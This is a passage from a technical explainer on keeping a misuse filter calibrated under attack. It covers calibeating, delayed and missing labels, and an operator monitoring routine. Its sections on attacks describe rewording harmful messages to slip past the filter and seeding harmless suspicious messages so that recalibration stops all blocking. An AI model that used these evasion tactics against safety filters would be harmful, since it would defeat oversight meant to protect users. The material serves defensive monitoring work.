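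These are worst cases. If the example filter's 10,000 messages arrived in random order, the penalty for using running rates would average only about 0.0002, and the Brier score would fall from 0.0123 to about 0.0099.

The number of score levels matters more. A filter that reports two decimals has 101 possible scores, and the basic bound for 10,000 messages rises to 0.10, about five times the Brier score of always forecasting the base rate. If nearly every message has its own score, the procedure has almost no earlier messages with the same score to learn from. An operator should first combine the scores into a few levels, although this loses some resolution.

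A long record also makes the new scores slow to change. Suppose the example filter has processed ten batches of 10,000 messages when the attack from the previous section begins, moving 100 harmful messages per batch from the top level to the bottom. In the first batch under attack, the harm rate at the top level is 42%, but the running rate over all batches falls only from 71% to 70%.

Starting a new record every month would solve this, and the theorem would still apply because a group can be any combination of score and month. But three score levels over twelve months make 36 groups, which raises the basic bound to 0.0005 for a million messages a year, about a fifth of the original reliability term.

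The same idea works for several filters at once. Two filters with three levels each give nine combinations, and the harm rate for each combination can reflect information from both filters. Ten such filters would give 59,049 combinations, too many to learn a harm rate for each. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the procedure separately for each filter and gives more weight to the filters that have done well so far. The extra error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of filters, but the guarantee is weaker because it matches the best single filter after recalibration, not the combination.

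### Staying calibrated while calibeating

The new scores can be miscalibrated too. In the five-message example, the two messages with a new score of 1.00 had different outcomes. If every new score were different, each message would form its own group and the reliability term would equal the whole Brier score.

Foster and Hart's 2023 paper also gives a randomised version that calibrates the new scores separately within each original score level. It rounds the new scores to a fixed grid. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer messages per value. For three levels and a million messages, the bound is lowest, at 0.0015, with about 22 grid values. The bound limits both the new reliability term and the distance from the original refinement, but it is more than 30 times the bound for the simple procedure.

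Two papers from 2026 close most of this gap. Chen and colleagues prove that calibeating is as hard as a standard problem in online learning, doing nearly as well as the best constant forecast in hindsight. They also give the first calibrated method whose distance from the original refinement shrinks at the best possible rate. Its reliability term shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√T, and they ask whether one method could achieve the best known rates for both.

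*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method for recalibrating a filter continuously under attack. The method first calculates the running harm rates, then chooses at random between neighbouring grid values so that the final scores stay calibrated. It needs about 1/ε³ messages to bring the ECE down to ε and the Brier score to within ε² of the refinement. For an ECE of 0.01, that is about a million messages, ignoring constants and logarithms, provided the original filter has no more than about 100 distinct scores.

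A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the running-rate procedure also works for other proper scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but not for all bounded ones. A fixed threshold corresponds to a score that jumps, so the result for smooth scores doesn't cover it.

Suppose a filter has only one score level and blocks when the running harm rate is 0.5 or higher. Attackers who can work out the rate send a harmless message whenever the filter would block and a harmful one whenever it would not. Every decision is then wrong, whereas blocking everything would have been wrong only about half the time. Yet the running rate settles near 0.5 and the Brier score near 0.25, which equals the refinement, as the theorem guarantees.

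To fix this, Foster and Hart group messages by each combination of original and new score and calibrate within those groups, as their randomised version does. They prove that the new scores are then safe to use for any decision with bounded payoffs. In the long run, no other fixed way of responding to the same scores would have done better, and the original scores add nothing useful.

### Missing and late labels

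In these games, the forecaster learns every outcome before making the next forecast. The operator of a misuse filter, however, may label only one message in a thousand, weeks later, and mostly messages that the filter blocked.

Scarce labels are the easiest problem to handle. If reviewers label a random sample of messages at each score level, the harm rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate at that level. The error term then depends on the number of labels, not the number of messages. For the example filter, the basic bound with 10,000 labels is 0.0031, even if they come from ten million messages. The sample also has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows which messages reviewers will check can behave well on those.

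Late labels don't weaken some guarantees if the delay is independent of the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a related method for monitoring AI systems that answer from retrieved documents. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends guarantees for calibration within many groups to delayed outcomes.

For misuse, the labeling delay often depends on the outcome. Suppose reviewers clear harmless messages within a day, but experts need a month to confirm harmful ones. When all 58 harmless messages at the example filter's top level have labels but only half of the 142 harmful ones do, the measured harm rate is 55% instead of 71%. The operator can avoid this bias by waiting until every message in a batch has a label, but it will then react later.

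Labels that never arrive are a worse problem than late ones. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a similar problem in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels instead of a probability. Most existing methods for adversarial data assume that the true label is always revealed, and earlier work on missing labels assumes that the data don't change.

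If reviewers label only blocked messages, the attack on the example filter moves its recalibrated scores in the wrong direction. The top score, which goes to messages the filter still catches, falls from 0.71 to 0.42. The bottom score, which goes to the new misses, stays at 0.002 because nobody checks messages with that score, although the share of them that is harmful has risen to 1.3%.

Even complete and immediate labels would not restore the filter's ability to detect harm. Calibeating only guarantees a Brier score close to the refinement, which the attack raises from 0.0097 to 0.0179 for the example filter.

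### The threshold trap

Recalibration can also make the filter let more harm through. The table shows the example filter after the attack, with a threshold of 0.5 throughout.

| | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the three levels | 0.01, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.013, 0.05, 0.42 |
| Reliability | 0.0041 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Brier score | 0.0220 | 0.0179 |
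| Messages blocked | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful messages passed | 158 | 200 |

The reliability term and the Brier score both improve, but the filter no longer blocks anything. An automatic system that recalibrated every month and kept the threshold at 0.5 would disable the filter without an error message.

Attackers could also cause this on purpose by sending harmless messages that look suspicious. Before the attack, 142 of the 200 messages at the top level are harmful. Adding 85 harmless ones lowers the harm rate to just under 50%, so a recalibrated filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let every message at that level through.

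Whether blocking nothing is a mistake depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block. If they are equally bad, blocking nothing is correct, because the top level now contains 58 harmless messages and only 42 harmful ones. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 0.1 no matter how the scores change, and the filter should still block the top level.

This problem affects operators who chose 0.5 because it separated the old scores well, not because they judged a miss and a false block equally bad. When they recalibrate, they should either set a new threshold based on how bad each error is or adjust the old threshold in the same way as the scores. For the example filter, any new threshold between 0.05 and 0.42 would block the same messages as before.

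The new score of 0.42 is also unreliable because it is the harm rate among people who face a filter that blocks the top level. Once the filter stops blocking, attackers no longer need to reword their messages. If they went back to the old wording for the 100 reworded messages, the harm rate at the top level would return to 71%, and the filter would block that level again after the next recalibration. The filter could alternate between months when it blocks the top level and months when it blocks nothing.

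### A monitoring routine

Resolution divided by uncertainty is the figure to watch most closely, because it is the skill score the filter would have after perfect recalibration. The table shows how this ratio and the other terms respond to four changes in the example filter or its traffic. In the last row, a software update adds 1 to the log-odds of every score.

| What happens | Uncertainty | Resolution / uncertainty | Reliability | Harm rate at the bottom level |
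|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.0026 | 0.2% |
| 100 attackers reword their messages | 0.020 | 0.09 | 0.0041 | 1.3% |
| The same 100 attackers leave | 0.010 | 0.19 | 0.0042 | 0.2% |
| The base rate doubles | 0.038 | 0.60 | 0.0011 | 0.4% |
| An update raises all scores | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.0119 | 0.2% |

Reliability alone would be a poor alarm because it is almost the same whether the attackers have left or found a way past the filter, and it improves when misuse doubles. Only the update requires immediate recalibration.

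An operator could run the following routine every week or month, depending on how quickly labels arrive.

Reviewers label a random sample from every score level, including the lowest, without seeing the scores. They also relabel some old messages. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the reviewers or the policy may have changed, and the operator should resolve the difference before comparing any terms of the decomposition.

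**Check resolution.** With the audit of 1,400 messages described earlier, the 95% interval for the example filter's normal resolution is about 0.0082 to 0.0116. The attack lowers it to 0.0017, far more than chance would explain. After a drop like this, the operator should look at the bottom level first:

- If its harm rate has risen, attackers have probably found a way around the filter. The operator should investigate the harmful messages that passed, look for shared wording or accounts, and retrain the filter on them. Recalibration can wait.
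- If its harm rate is steady and uncertainty has fallen, harmful users have probably left. The operator should leave the scores and the threshold alone for the time being, because those users may return.

A rise in **uncertainty** means that more of the traffic is harmful or that the reviewers' standards have changed. The operator should find out which users or topics account for the increase. If the filter still ranks messages as well as before, the operator only needs to correct the filter's odds for the new base rate.

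If reliability has worsened while resolution and uncertainty are steady, the operator should look for a change in the filter's software or settings, then recalibrate. After retraining, the operator has to start a new record for each score, because a score of 0.90 from the new model doesn't mean the same as 0.90 from the old one.

Before using the new scores, the operator runs recent traffic through the recalibrated filter and compares what it would block with what the current filter blocks. If the recalibrated filter would let through a whole score level that is now blocked, as happens to the top level in the threshold trap, someone should explicitly approve the change.
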